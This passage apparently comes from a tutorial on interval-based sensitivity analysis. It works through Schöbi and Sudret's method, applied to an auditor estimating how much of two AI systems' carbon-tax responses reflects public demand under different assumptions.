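The direct way to find them is a double loop, in which an outer loop tries many parameter values and an inner loop estimates the index for each, but this takes a great many runs of the model. Schöbi and Sudret instead fit a fast polynomial approximation to a limited number of runs, chosen to cover all the allowed parameter values, and compute the indices from it. They check the results against the double loop on three examples.

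For the carbon tax, suppose the auditor accepts that demand is uniform around today's level but knows only that the edge of its range lies between 0.1 and 1. A's human share is then between 25% and 78%, and B's is between 0% and 97%. The intervals overlap, so neither system ranks first without further assumptions. If she can argue that the edge lies between 0.1 and 0.4, A's share is between 25% and 73% and B's is 0, so A ranks first throughout that range. Computing the intervals helps her see which assumption to argue about, in this case whether the public might ever want a change of more than 0.5.

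The width of each interval depends on the auditor's assumptions. If she drops the assumption of equal weights and allows any distribution from −1 to 1, the intervals become 0 to 80% for A and 0 to 99% for B, and she can conclude almost nothing about either system. If she keeps the equal weights but allows the variance of the systems' own driver to be anywhere from 0.0025 to 0.04, A's interval widens from 25–78% to 8–93%. A developer could shrink the interval by claiming to know more than it does, so the auditor should ask for the evidence behind each assumed limit.

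Schöbi and Sudret also assume that the inputs are independent, and an AI system trained on public opinion will usually break that assumption. The smallest and largest responses don't depend on the assumption if the auditor sets public demand herself and holds the system's own driver fixed. For demands from −1 to 1, the smallest response is 0.2 for A and 0 for B, and the largest is 1 for both.
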